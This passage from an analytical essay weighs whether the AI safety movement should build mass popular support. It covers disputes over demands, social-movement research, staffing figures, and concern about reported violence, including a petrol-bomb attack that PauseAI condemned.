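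Leicht replies that popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, are not necessarily good policy, and that a movement taking up everyone's complaints may leave out extinction risk when it comes to writing a law. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

The Seismic poll supports both sides. If extinction is the public's lowest priority, people campaigning to prevent it badly need allies, but those allies will also find it the easiest demand to give up. Gamson found that protest groups with a single demand won more often, which would support Leicht, but Goldstone's reanalysis cast doubt on that finding. L5's record supports McCoy, since its volunteers did much better when they had powerful allies.

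Both sides also worry about violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

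Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect. The comparison is reasonable, but climate change threatens people gradually. Someone who believes everyone will die within a few years may be less patient, so campaigners who make that claim have more reason than most to word it carefully.

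A mass base would help the AI safety community most if a big donor left, because thousands of small donors seldom all leave at once. It would also make the community harder for companies to absorb, since they can hire its researchers but not the voters who support it. It would help least if AI arrived soon, because a large membership takes years to build. It might also hasten a partisan split. Environmentalists kept both expert and mass support by housing them in different organisations, with scientists and lawyers in some and marchers in others. The AI safety community has begun to divide in the same way, but its campaigning side is still small. Advocacy groups employed only about 80 of its 1,100 staff in 2025, and 20 of those worked for PauseAI.
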